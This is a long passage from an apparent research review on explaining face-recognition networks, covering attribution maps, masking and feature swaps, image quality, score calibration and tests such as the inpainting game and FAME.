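The mismatch may also arise because the maps are coarse. The last layers of a network divide the image into only a few cells, so one cell can include parts of both an eyebrow and an eye. For that reason, Borsukiewicz, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, made their maps from nine layers near the start of each network, where the grid is finer.

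Their method starts with two photographs of the same person. The network produces an embedding for each, and the program calculates the cosine similarity between them. It then calculates the gradient of this score for every filter at every position in the chosen layer. It sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies each remaining one by the filter's response and adds up the results at each position. If two filters at one position have gradients of 0.2 and −0.1 and responses of 3 and 5, that position gets a value of 0.2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 0.6.

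The team enlarged the finished maps to fit the photographs. A separate program labelled each pixel as one of 19 classes, such as nose, left eyebrow or hair. The broad class "face" includes areas such as the cheeks and forehead. The team applied this procedure to nine networks, using 10 to 20 photographs of each of 1,000 celebrities.

Almost the whole face had some effect on the score, but the highest values were near its centre. Of the top 1 percent of pixels, 19 to 30 percent were on the nose, depending on the network, and about half belonged to the general face class. No more than 3 percent were on any one eye or eyebrow.

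To check that the maps had found relevant pixels, Borsukiewicz and colleagues blacked out the 1 percent of pixels ranked highest and measured the cosine similarity again. It fell by an average of 0.115, compared with 0.029 when they blacked out the same number of pixels at random. Photographs of the same person had started with an average similarity of about 0.47, so the larger drop was roughly a quarter of that. The maps for this check all came from one network, but blacking out the pixels they ranked highest reduced similarity more than random blackouts did in all nine networks, which suggests that the networks depend on some of the same areas.

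The check is less demanding than it appears because random positions can fall on the hair or the background, while the map's highest-ranked pixels lie mostly in the middle of the face. A map that only marked the middle of every face might also do much better than chance. Comparing the map with random pixels from the centre of the face would have been stricter.

The maps also varied a lot between photographs. For one person, the nose's share of the top pixels ranged from 4 to 44 percent. An average ranking of features can therefore be a poor guide to what lowered a particular photograph's score.

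Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, are more sceptical of maps made after a network has produced its answer. They point out that researchers cannot reliably measure how faithfully such maps reflect a network's reasoning, and that the maps often look similar for correct and incorrect answers.

### How the nose can matter and still be replaceable

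The maps seem to conflict with the part swaps. In the maps, the eyes and eyebrows together contain 5 to 9 percent of the most relevant pixels, and the nose contains several times as many. Yet Ferrari and colleagues found that swapping the nose seldom changed the identification, while swapping the eyes and eyebrows often did.

Some of the nose's lead comes from its size. In the smallest ArcFace network that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested, the nose made up 10.8 percent of all the pixels with a positive effect and 20.5 percent of the top 1 percent. The combined share of the eyes and eyebrows rose from 5.3 to 9.4 percent. Both shares nearly doubled, so a pixel on the nose was only slightly more likely to reach the top group than one on an eye or eyebrow. The pattern was similar in most of the networks. But in the two InceptionResnetV1 networks, the nose's share more than tripled while the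 share of the eyes and eyebrows grew by about half, so size can't explain the whole difference there.

The two methods also measure the effects of different changes. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the existing nose. A swap replaces it with another complete nose, in the right place and with blended edges. If the new nose produces similar filter responses, the embedding moves very little, even though the network is sensitive to that part of the image. Ferrari and colleagues note that people can barely notice many of the nose swaps, whereas new eyes change the look of the whole face.

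A score can also change without changing the identification, so the nose can contribute to the score in every photograph even if swapping it changes few identifications. The drop of 0.115 in the map test would reduce an average similarity of 0.47 to about 0.36, which is still above the thresholds of 0.15 to 0.25 in the IDFace study. This comparison is rough because the networks differ. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured only scores, and Doh and colleagues, Santos and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues also reported scores for their edits. Ferrari and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues reported only whether the identification was right.

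A region can also contain plenty of information that the network can get from other parts of the face. Ozturk and colleagues trained separate networks to verify people from small squares cut from 112-by-112-pixel face images. Squares from the middle gave the best results. A network trained on a single central square of 56 by 56 pixels, a quarter of the image, was about as accurate as one trained on the full face. In a standard aligned photograph, that square probably includes the eyes as well as the nose, so the result doesn't show how much the nose contributes alone.

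In most of the datasets, squares from the lower half of the face did better than those from the upper half. The order reversed in a dataset where the same people appeared with different beards and moustaches. How informative a region is therefore depends partly on what varies between a person's photographs. It also depends on which other regions are visible. The lower face alone can be enough to verify someone, even if covering it does little harm when the eyes are visible.

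*VOIDFace* (2025) gives a direct counter-example to the claim that the eye region is important. It describes a network that processes a face as separate patches. Used alone, the nose patch gave the highest accuracy, and leaving it out reduced accuracy the most. Leaving out either eye usually didn't reduce accuracy, and leaving out the mouth or eyebrows reduced it only a little. These are accuracy figures, so they don't show how the scores changed.

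One likely reason for the disagreement is that removing one eye leaves the other, which carries much of the same information. Neither eye therefore seems important when the researcher removes them one at a time. Ferrari and colleagues replaced both at once. Nothing else in the face can easily substitute for the nose. But this doesn't explain the small loss from the eyebrows, which were the most important feature for Zhang and colleagues. The networks learned from different data and in different ways, so they may depend on different features.

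Ozturk and colleagues also built a network whose score can be divided exactly among regions. It computes a separate embedding for each of 33 small squares and averages them to represent the face. If f(i, A) is the embedding of square i in photograph A, and K is the number of squares, the dot product of the two averages is

F(A) · F(B) = (1 / K²) × the sum of f(i, A) · f(j, B) over all pairs of squares i and j

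The score is the cosine similarity of the two averages, so each pair of squares makes a known contribution to it. This network verified faces nearly as well as leading networks. An ordinary network mixes information from different regions before it produces the embedding, so its score cannot be broken down this way. Researchers instead have to infer a region's importance from the effect of changing it, and the answer depends on whether they cover, blur or replace it.

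## The view that the drop reflects image quality or the scale of the score

Blurring a whole photograph lowers its score, even though the blur doesn't target any one feature. Editing a single feature may lower the score in much the same way. Covering an eyebrow leaves the network with less usable information, just as poor light or a shaky camera does. The drop may therefore reflect image quality rather than any special role for eyebrows.

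People may also misread a cosine as a probability, even though a large drop in the cosine can leave the chance of a correct match almost unchanged.

These ideas account for blur and noise, which have no particular location and which masks and attribution maps don't address. Researchers can also test them. If quality is what matters, an estimate of image quality that doesn't measure individual features, such as noses or eyebrows, should still pick out the comparisons that go wrong.

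*Inducing Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Face Recognition* (Xie, Byrne and Zisserman, 2020) gives an example of why a similarity score needs an uncertainty estimate. A network gave two pairs of photographs a cosine similarity of about 0.4. One pair showed the same person, but the second photograph was too poor to recognise. The other pair showed two different people in usable photographs. The low score was misleading for the first pair and correct for the second, but the two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

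Image quality here means how useful an image is to the network, which is not the same as how good it looks. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) treats visual quality as only a partial guide to recognition, and judges compressed portraits mainly by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and compressed images.

### Learning quality from photographs of the same person

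Xie and colleagues needed examples of good and bad images to train a quality estimator. Human ratings are expensive and subjective, so they used a recognition network's scores instead. They split VGGFace2, a collection of about 3.3 million photographs, into two halves with about 4,300 people in each. They trained a network on one half and used it to score every pair of photographs of the same person in the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated this. This produced about 500 million scores.

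Each score belongs to a pair, so the team had to work out what it implied about each image. They assumed that the worse image sets the score. They then trained a second network, PCNet, to give every image a confidence, such that the lower confidence in each pair matches the pair's cosine. If s₁ and s₂ are the two confidences and y is the cosine, the training error is

error = (min(s₁, s₂) − y)²

Suppose two sharp photographs of Anna have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.4 with a blurred one. PCNet can fit all three cosines by rating each sharp photograph 0.8 and the blurred one 0.4. After training, it can rate a photograph without comparing it to another.

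The team tested PCNet on IJB-C, a difficult collection of photographs and video frames, with three recognition networks that were not used to train it. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000, ResNet-50 accepted 43.3 percent of the same-person pairs. When the team discarded the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest confidence, it accepted 64.1 percent of the remaining pairs, and when they discarded 40 percent, it accepted 76.9 percent. For ResNet-101, discarding 10 percent raised the figure from 24.9 to 67.1 percent, while two earlier quality measures raised it to 54.8 and 59.2 percent.

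These results support the prediction. PCNet has no list of facial features, yet it finds many of the comparisons that fail. Its main weakness is the assumption that a same-person score below 1 always means that one image lacks information. Two sharp photographs taken 20 years apart may also score low, and training would then treat one of them as lacking information. The average person in VGGFace2 has about 363 photographs, so most images appear in hundreds of pairs, which should reduce the effect of such cases.

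### From random dropout to decision confidence

PCNet rates each image separately, so it can't account for how two particular images compare. Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, estimated the uncertainty of each comparison instead.

Huber and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Designers normally use it only during training. Huber and colleagues ran each photograph through the network 100 times, with different units switched off each time, and got 100 slightly different embeddings. For each entry in the embedding, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how much that entry varied between runs.

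They then worked out how much this variation could move the cosine. For embeddings x and y of length 1, with standard deviations Δx and Δy, the uncertainty of the score is

Δ(S) = √[Σ y(i)² Δx(i)² + Σ x(i)² Δy(i)²]

For example, the embeddings x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. If the entries of x vary by 0.05 and 0.02, and both entries of y by 0.01, the formula's four terms add up to 0.00184. The square root is 0.043, so the score is 0.96 give or take about 0.04. The team assumed that the entries vary independently to keep the calculation simple.

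An uncertainty of 0.04 matters more when the score is close to the threshold. To reflect this, Huber and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch from non-match to match with an S-shaped curve:

δ(S) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(S − d))]

Here d is the threshold, and α sets how steep the curve is. The team propagated the score uncertainty through the curve and subtracted the result from 1 to get the decision confidence. With α = 5, which they used for two of their three networks, the slope is 1.25 at the threshold and 0.63 at a score 0.35 above it. Under the standard approximation, which multiplies the score uncertainty by the slope, an uncertainty of 0.04 gives a confidence of 0.95 at the threshold and 0.975 at the higher score.

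The simplest alternative is to use the distance between the score and the threshold as the confidence. Every pair with the same score then gets the same confidence, however poor the photographs. To compare this distance with decision confidence, the team discarded the least confident decisions under each measure and counted the same-person pairs that the system still missed. Decision confidence did slightly better on Adience, whose photographs vary greatly in quality, and clearly better on XQLFW, which combines ordinary photographs with artificially degraded ones. In one example, two non-match decisions lay almost equally far from the threshold, and the wrong one received the lower decision confidence.

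In a separate test, the team compared score uncertainty with a simple check that discards image pairs based on the quality of the worse image. The quality check sometimes did better, which fits the idea that one poor photograph is often enough to explain a low score.

### Turning a similarity into a probability

A decision confidence of 0.95 at the threshold is implausible as a probability of being correct, because errors are common there. Huber's measure ranks decisions by reliability, but estimating the chance that a match is correct requires a different calculation.

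Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, start from pairs whose correct answers they know. They fit one smooth curve, g, to the scores of same-person pairs and another, f, to the scores of different-person pairs. For a new score s, the probability that both images show one person is

P(same person) = g(s) / [g(s) + f(s)]

If a score of 0.40 is nine times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs, the probability is 0.90.

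That figure assumes that half of all comparisons involve the same person. In a gallery search, nearly all involve different people. If only one comparison in 1,000 involved the same person, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.9 percent. Neto and colleagues used equal proportions in their experiments but point out that operators can use their own.

Converting cosine scores to probabilities keeps them in the same order as long as a higher cosine always makes a same-person pair relatively more likely, so the person who ranked first by cosine still ranks first by probability.

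The team tested the PIC score with five recognition networks on four collections of photographs, and compared its confidence values with the share of decisions that were correct. For ArcFace on Adience, the average difference was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the distance from the threshold. Huber's measure needs an uncertainty for every entry, which only one of the five networks supplied. With that network on Adience, Huber's measure was off by 4.4 points on average but by 91 points in the worst group of decisions. For ArcFace on an easier collection, the PIC score was off by 0.9 points on average but by 55 points in the worst group, probably because few pairs had ambiguous scores.

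Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, kept the distance from the threshold but corrected its scale. If τ is the threshold, their confidence in a match is

c = ½ + ½ × (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

A score at the threshold gets a confidence of 0.5, and a cosine of 1 gets a confidence of 1. A similar formula covers non-matches. On a standard set of face pairs, this confidence averaged 70.65 percent for a network that was right 99.55 percent of the time. Anyone who read the confidence as the chance of being right would have thought the network much less reliable than it was.

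To correct this, the team multiplies the angle between the embeddings by one number and adds another. They use labelled pairs to choose the two numbers so that same-person cosines move towards 1 and different-person cosines towards −1. The threshold moves with the scores, so every decision stays the same. After the correction, the average confidence was 98.79 percent.

### Why equal drops can mean different losses

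A logistic curve, the same S shape that Huber and colleagues used, shows how much the starting score matters. Take a steepness of 20 and a threshold of 0.35:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−20(s − 0.35))]

| Cosine | Xu's confidence before correction | Logistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.769 | 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.654 | 0.982 |
| 0.40 | 0.538 | 0.731 |

The cosine falls by 0.15 from each row to the next. On the logistic curve, the first fall lowers confidence by 1.7 percentage points and the second by 25. Xu's uncorrected confidence follows a straight line, so it drops 11.5 points each time. A reader who treats cosines as confidence also wrongly assumes that equal falls in the cosine mean equal falls in confidence.

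The steepness and threshold in this example are made up, but real scores follow a similar shape. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* sorts pairs into 400 bands by cosine distance and calculates the balance of same-person and different-person pairs in each. The balance follows an S-shaped curve, and the researchers fitted a logistic function to it. They caution that anyone using the method on new images needs to fit the curve to suitable labelled pairs first.

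The curve changes how large the effects of some feature edits appear. Yuan's team measured a fall from 1.00 to 0.76 after changing the eyes, which would lower the probability on the example curve by only about 0.03 of a percentage point.

### Damaged photographs, from 2017 to 2026

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* (Grm, Štruc and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of different kinds of image damage. The researchers trained four networks (AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet) on about 1.8 million photographs and tested them on 6,000 pairs, damaging only one image in each pair.

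Strong blur, noise, excess brightness and missing pixels all reduced accuracy considerably. JPEG compression did little harm until it reached its lowest quality setting, which replaces each block of eight by eight pixels with a single colour. At that setting, accuracy was about the same as with a Gaussian blur of sigma 5, which leaves a similar amount of detail. Lower contrast also did little harm, and accuracy stayed well above 90 percent even after the team removed more than 60 percent of the contrast. The networks based their decisions on cosine scores, but the team reported only accuracy, so the results don't show how far the scores fell.

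Newer networks have much the same weaknesses. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 19 networks on 20 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths. AdaFace, a network designed to cope with poor images, was right for 99.83 percent of undamaged pairs. Its accuracy, averaged over the five strengths, was 99.48 percent with JPEG compression, 87.68 percent with Gaussian noise and 87.34 percent with an out-of-focus blur. Noise can also cause a failure before any score is computed, as when a commercial service from Tencent found no face in nearly half of the images with Gaussian noise.

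Pangelinan and colleagues (2026) tested ten AdaFace networks and reported thresholds as well as accuracy. In a gallery with two photographs per person, the best threshold for clear probes was 0.495, and 99.8 percent of the enrolled people scored above it. When the probes were blurred with a sigma of 4, only 33 percent scored above the same threshold. All ten networks still ranked the same person first for 86 percent of the blurred probes, and that person was almost always the correct match.

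Lowering the threshold to 0.368 restored most of the lost matches. The system then accepted 91 percent of the blurred probes of enrolled people and still rejected 91 percent of the strangers. Most of the information needed to identify people had therefore survived the blur, and much of the apparent failure came from using a threshold suited to clearer photographs.

When the damage was more severe, however, a new threshold couldn't make up for the information lost from the image. With probes shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, even the best threshold, 0.322, accepted only 64 percent of the enrolled people and rejected 65 percent of the strangers.

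The same cosine can therefore mean different things for clear and blurred photographs. Suppose confidence came from a logistic curve with a steepness of 20 and its midpoint at the best threshold for each kind of photograph. A cosine of 0.40 would then give a confidence of 13 percent for a clear probe and 65 percent for a blurred one. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a logistic formula that allows for such differences by combining the cosine with other information about the pair.

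The best threshold can fall partly because poor images also make strangers look less alike to the network. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, searched a gallery of 167 synthetic faces with ArcFace. Blur and low resolution caused more missed matches, but false matches were most common when images were close to their original quality. The team thinks this is likely because damage also lowers the similarity between strangers. However, low contrast and high brightness could produce many false matches. Xu and colleagues warn that two very blurry images may score high because neither has enough detail to tell the faces apart. A correction based only on scores would then assign high confidence to a bad match, so they add a separate estimate of image quality.

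In both old and new tests, the harm from blur grows unevenly. *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports that light blur left ArcFace's ability to recognise faces essentially unchanged, while moderate and heavy blur reduced it sharply. *FaceMoE* (2026), on a network for low-resolution faces, reports only marginal changes with a blur of sigma 1 and a substantial loss of accuracy with sigma 5. A small score drop after a mild edit is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a stronger version of the same edit.

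### Why the location still matters

Neither image quality nor calibration explains why changes of the same size have different effects in different places. In the masking experiments, a rectangle over the eyebrows reduced accuracy far more than rectangles of the same size at random positions. Grm and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed pixels. The region around the eyes mattered most, followed by the eyes themselves, the nose and the mouth. The size of the regions may explain part of that order, but not the difference between rectangles of the same size.

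A quality estimator such as PCNet might correctly give a lower value to the photograph with no eyebrows, but its single value for the whole image doesn't show why that mask did more damage than another. Quality could instead be defined as the information a network can use, and the eyebrows may well contain more of it than the cheeks. But anyone who explains the drop this way accepts that some parts of the face matter more to the network than others.

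A more basic limit of calibration is that it can't explain why hiding some pixels lowers the score more than hiding others. In the test by Borsukiewicz's team, blacking out the pixels that the attribution maps ranked highest lowered the cosine about four times as much as blacking out random ones. A calibration curve could change how serious either drop looks, but both tests used the same photographs with the same starting scores, and the difference was already present in the raw cosines.

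## Separating the effect of a facial feature from the effect of the edit

Covering an eyebrow with a black rectangle removes the eyebrow from the picture and adds a rectangle, and both changes affect the network's confidence score. Attributing the whole drop to the missing eyebrow assumes that the rectangle itself had no effect, while attributing it to poor image quality assumes that similar damage elsewhere would have lowered the score about as much. Researchers have to measure the two effects separately to choose between these explanations.

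### What the edit adds to the picture

A network's early filters respond to edges, and a patch adds edges of its own. On a row of evenly lit skin where every pixel has a brightness of 150, a filter with the weights 1, 0 and −1 gives 150 − 150 = 0. At the border of a black patch, where the three pixels are 150, 150 and 0, the same filter gives 150. The later layers then receive a strong signal from a line that isn't part of the face, which can move the embedding.

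*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) warns that filling pixels with one colour or with random values adds this kind of sharp detail. The picture may then be so unlike the training images that the network's output becomes arbitrary. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) notes that removing pixels changes the kind of image the network receives, which can itself affect recognition.

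Tests with face masks suggest that recognition depends on the cover's appearance as well as on what it hides. In 2020, NIST tested 152 algorithms on photographs with masks drawn on by computer. Many made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones, according to Route Fifty's *Technology getting better at recognizing masked subjects* (2020). A mask of a given shape hides the same nose and mouth whatever its colour, so the hidden features can't explain that difference. In an earlier round, NIST had found that algorithms performed worse with black masks than with surgical blue ones, but cautioned that it hadn't had time to test colour fully.

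Blur avoids hard edges, but it may not remove the feature. In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues (2026) altered 1 percent of the pixels in each photograph, chosen with an attribution method called Grad-CAM++. Replacing those pixels with black, white, random or average-coloured ones reduced the average accuracy of seven networks to about 77 percent in each case. Blurring them left it at 96.6 percent, practically the same as for unaltered photographs. The comparison can't show whether blur preserved most of the information or the other fills reduced accuracy mainly by looking unnatural.

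The amount of face hidden doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. For one of the seven networks, blacking out the 0.5 percent of pixels ranked highest by the older Grad-CAM method cut accuracy from 96.5 to 74.7 percent. Blacking out ten times as many cut it only to 74.0 percent. That first 0.5 percent may have held nearly all the information that mattered, or even a small edit may have been enough to disrupt the network.

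An edit can also make a face easier for the network to recognise. *TransFIRA* (2025) gives examples in which mild blur did this by suppressing distracting detail or reducing the effect of poor alignment. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* shows one same-person pair whose embeddings moved closer together when the eyes or mouth were covered. If a score stays level after an edit, a gain from the edit may therefore have offset a loss from the missing feature.

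Feature swaps leave a complete face, but they also introduce unwanted changes. Blending hides the border by mixing two people's skin, and the light may fall differently on either side. Editing programs may also change the picture as a whole. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), image-editing models edited portraits four times in a row. Face similarity fell at every step, but most at the first, when a real photograph became a model-edited one. That step also included a requested change, so its larger drop is only a rough indication of how much the processing itself lowers similarity.

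The outline of a mask can also reveal what it covers. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a classifier retrained on masked pictures can learn the answer from the shape or position of the mask. A similar problem could arise without retraining, because a black cover cut to the outline of a thick eyebrow still looks rather like a thick eyebrow.

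### Redundancy, necessity and sufficiency

Even a perfectly clean removal can give a misleading result if another feature supplies the same information. Suppose that two photographs of one person have a cosine similarity of 0.60:

| Masked features | Cosine similarity | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| Eyes | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Eyebrows | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 0.30 | 0.30 |

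Masking the eyes or the eyebrows alone lowers confidence by 0.05, but masking both lowers it by 0.30. Masking the eyes thus lowers confidence by 0.05 when the eyebrows are visible and by 0.25 when they are hidden, and the same holds for masking the eyebrows. A small drop from a single mask therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use that feature. Averaging the 0.05 and 0.25 drops attributes 0.15 to each feature, and these averages add up to the full 0.30.

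The numbers are invented, and real networks may not behave this way. In the eyebrow-masking study by Zhang and colleagues, hiding the eyes and eyebrows together reduced accuracy by less than the sum of the reductions from hiding each alone.

A feature is necessary for a result if the result fails without it while the rest of the face stays the same. It is sufficient if the result holds with that feature alone. Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient depends on the result in question. In the example, with a match threshold of 0.35, neither the eyes nor the eyebrows are necessary for a match, because the score is still 0.55 when only one of them is hidden. At least one of them is necessary, because the score falls to 0.30 when both are hidden. These scores don't show whether the eyes are sufficient. To test that, a researcher would have to hide everything else, and the score might then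 be only 0.20.

Ozturk and colleagues trained networks on single squares of the face image to test whether one region is enough for recognition. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs, the network trained on the central quarter of the image was right for 99.72 percent of pairs, compared with 99.82 percent for the full-face network. A network trained on a well-placed square covering a sixteenth of the image reached 98.80 percent. But these networks were trained only on squares, so the results don't show that a network trained on whole faces could recognize people from one square.

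Necessity and sufficiency can also be matters of degree. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) looks for a set of inputs and a set of outputs such that, with high probability, an input is in the first set exactly when its output is in the second. For a fixed network, the set of all inputs that produce the chosen outputs is always a perfect match. But a set such as "every image that this network scores above 0.35" explains nothing about faces. The method therefore accepts some errors to find a set that people can describe.

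### The inpainting game

Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels a network used. Williford, May and Byrne (2020) addressed this in *Explainable Face Recognition* with a test called the "inpainting game", for which they made pairs of identities that differ in only one part of the face.

The study used 561 photographs of 95 people and defined eight facial regions, including the nose, the mouth, the eyebrows and each eye. One program located the regions by fitting a three-dimensional model to each face. A second program erased one region at a time and filled the hole with generated skin and features, which produced 4,488 altered photographs.

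Most of the alterations did not create a new identity, so the team applied a strict filter. They used two photographs of each person, with the same region altered in both. The original probe had to match the original person, and the altered probe had to match the altered version of that person. Each probe also had to be closer to its own version than to the other, and both matches had to pass a threshold set at a false match rate of one in 10,000. For a ResNet-101 network, 543 of 3,648 test cases (about 15 percent) passed.

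In each remaining case, the attribution method had to mark the parts of the original probe that made it resemble the real person more than the altered one. The team then replaced the marked pixels with those from the altered probe and checked whether the network now saw the new identity. A map could succeed by marking the whole face, so they compared methods at fixed false-alarm rates, meaning the share of pixels outside the altered region that a method wrongly marked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the identity changed, for ResNet-101:

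| Attribution method | All regions, 1% false alarms | All regions, 5% false alarms | Eyebrows, 1% false alarms | Eyebrows, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 98.1 |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4 | 79.2 | 6.5 | 94.2 |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7 | 58.2 | 6.6 | 64.2 |
| Mean EBP | 14.3 | 62.6 | 1.0 | 78.1 |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 54.3 |

The four EBP methods trace a result back through the network's units. DISE, one of the team's two new methods, covers small areas of the photograph and measures how the comparison changes. It did best here, and it worked better when the team filled the covered areas with a blurred version of the image rather than with grey.

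The team's other new method, Subtree EBP, nearly always found the eyebrows at the looser setting but almost never at the strict one. Williford and colleagues explain that Subtree EBP can't mark the eyebrows separately from the eyes because the network doesn't represent the two separately. DISE doesn't depend on the network's internal divisions. On a shallower network called LightCNN, however, Subtree EBP did better at the strict setting, scoring 25.0 percent to DISE's 20.2 percent.

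The game tests maps fairly because the decisive difference must lie inside the altered region. But the network might have responded to traces left by the filling program rather than to the new nose or eyebrows. Similar traces in both altered photographs could have helped the two match. A map that highlights the altered region would be right in either case, so the game can't show which features identify people. It also leaves out every edit that lowered the score without changing the identity.

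Building such a collection takes a lot of work, according to *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024). The paper describes an easier alternative, the "hiding game", which covers pixels in order, starting with those that a map ranks lowest. If the map is good, the network should still recognise the person when little of the face is left. This needs no new faces, but the covers are again unnatural.

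In *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023), Huber, Luu and colleagues created a test with a known answer by pasting 27 patches of 16 by 16 pixels onto one photograph in each pair, covering up to 55 percent of the image. In same-person pairs the patches came from a photograph of someone else, and in different-person pairs they came from the other photograph. Four networks that had made errors on at most 0.5 percent of the original pairs failed to match 44 to 65 percent of the same-person pairs after the edit.

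The team then restored the original pixels in the order of each attribution map's ranking and measured how quickly the errors disappeared. They used the area under the curve of missed matches, where lower is better. With ArcFace, this was 17.0 for a random order, 12.6 for their own gradient method, and between 5.3 and 7.8 for the moving-patch method from *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*. One version of the xCos method scored 18.7, worse than the random order. The moving-patch method took about 12 seconds per pair, compared with a quarter of a second for the gradient method.

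The team argues that a method able to explain natural errors should also find artificial ones. But a method that finds artificial errors can't be assumed to explain natural ones, because pasted squares have hard edges and the method might find them by those edges alone.

### Do relevance maps carry over to other networks?

Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance*, instead tested whether one network's map could identify pixels that mattered to another network.

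The researchers used 20 networks of the same design. Ten had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, and ten on the face photographs used for VGG-Face. The researchers then retrained the final layer of each network to recognise either the identity or the gender of 101 people, with five random starts for each combination of initial training data and task. All 20 networks were more than 98 percent accurate.

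The team made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the raw score for one answer and divides it among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, which is negative if the pixel counted against the answer. The team then masked the pixels with the largest shares, positive or negative, and tested the networks again.

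Accuracy fell towards chance as the masks grew. Masks from a network with a different random start, or from one trained for the other task, lowered a network's accuracy about as much as its own masks did. Masks from a network with different initial training lowered accuracy less in three of the four groups.

Both masks in that last comparison hid the same number of pixels, so the amount hidden can't explain why a network's own mask usually did more harm. The arrangement of the hidden pixels might explain some of the difference. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking scattered pixels affects a classifier differently from masking adjoining ones, whatever information the mask hides.

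The agreement between random starts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Crawford and colleagues froze all the convolutional layers and retrained only the final one, so networks with the same initial training shared almost all their weights. They make the same point about the agreement between tasks. They reported only accuracy, so their results don't show how far a correct answer's score fell before the answer became wrong.

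### Blending regions to find directions in the embedding

A score drop is a single number, but an edit can move an embedding in many directions. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues studied those directions in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. They blended one person's eyes, nose or lower face into another person's photograph and softened the border with a Gaussian kernel. Their 163 photographs allow 26,406 such combinations for each region.

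For each recipient, the team averaged the embeddings of all the blends and subtracted that average from each one. This removes whatever the blends share, including the recipient's identity and any constant effect of the blending. Suppose blending always adds 0.10 to one entry of the embedding, and three noses add 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02. The three blends differ from the original by 0.13, 0.09 and 0.08. These differences average 0.10, and subtracting that average leaves only the effects of the noses.

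The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. To see what each direction represented, they moved an embedding along it and used a second network to turn the result into a picture. In three recognition networks, the main directions for the nose appeared to be its length, the prominence of its bridge and its width. For the eye region, they were sunken or shadowed eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. The first direction for the lower face was facial hair, which worried the team because people can easily change it.

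Subtracting the average can't remove an artefact that varies with the donor. For example, if a donor's skin is darker than the recipient's, the blend may have a shadow around the eyes. Some of the "shadowed eyes" direction could come from such mismatches. Plesh and colleagues also named the directions subjectively, by looking at the reconstructed pictures, and they didn't measure how much each direction lowers a match score.

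### FAME: changing pixels without a patch

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) makes many tiny changes to a photograph instead of using patches, and records where the changes accumulate. The method, Feature Activation Map Explanation, adapts a procedure that Günther and others had developed for fooling networks.

The method starts with the cosine similarity between a probe and a gallery photograph. It calculates the gradient of this score for every pixel, then adjusts the pixels in the direction that lowers the score. If x is the current image and g is the gradient, each step is

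x ← x − (1/255) × g / max|g|

The pixel with the strongest influence changes by one brightness level out of 255, and the others change by less. After 500 steps, the method subtracts the original photograph from the result, ignores the signs and blurs the differences into a smooth map. The map is brightest where the photograph changed most.

Zhang and Günther also used the method to test Grad-CAM's assumption that each cell in its coarse grid responds mainly to the pixels beneath it. This was roughly true in a shallow network, but in deeper ones the cells at the top of the grid responded to the centre of the face. A Grad-CAM value shown over the eyebrows may therefore partly reflect the nose.

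They compared five methods on three networks and three collections of face images, which included sunglasses, scarves, profile views and shots from distant cameras. In the deletion test, they removed pixels from the probe in the order given by each map, 10 percent at a time, and measured verification accuracy. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so the area under the accuracy curve is small. In the insertion test, they added pixels back, so a large area is better. The table gives the results for matching frontal to profile photographs with the largest network, and the time needed for 700 pairs.

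| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 85.21 | 366 |
| Grad-CAM, element by element | 59.26 | 94.36 | 456 |
| FGGB | 58.66 | 90.85 | 9,559 |
| CorrRISE | 56.31 | 96.07 | 7,426 |
| FAME | 55.82 | 96.24 | 2,116 |

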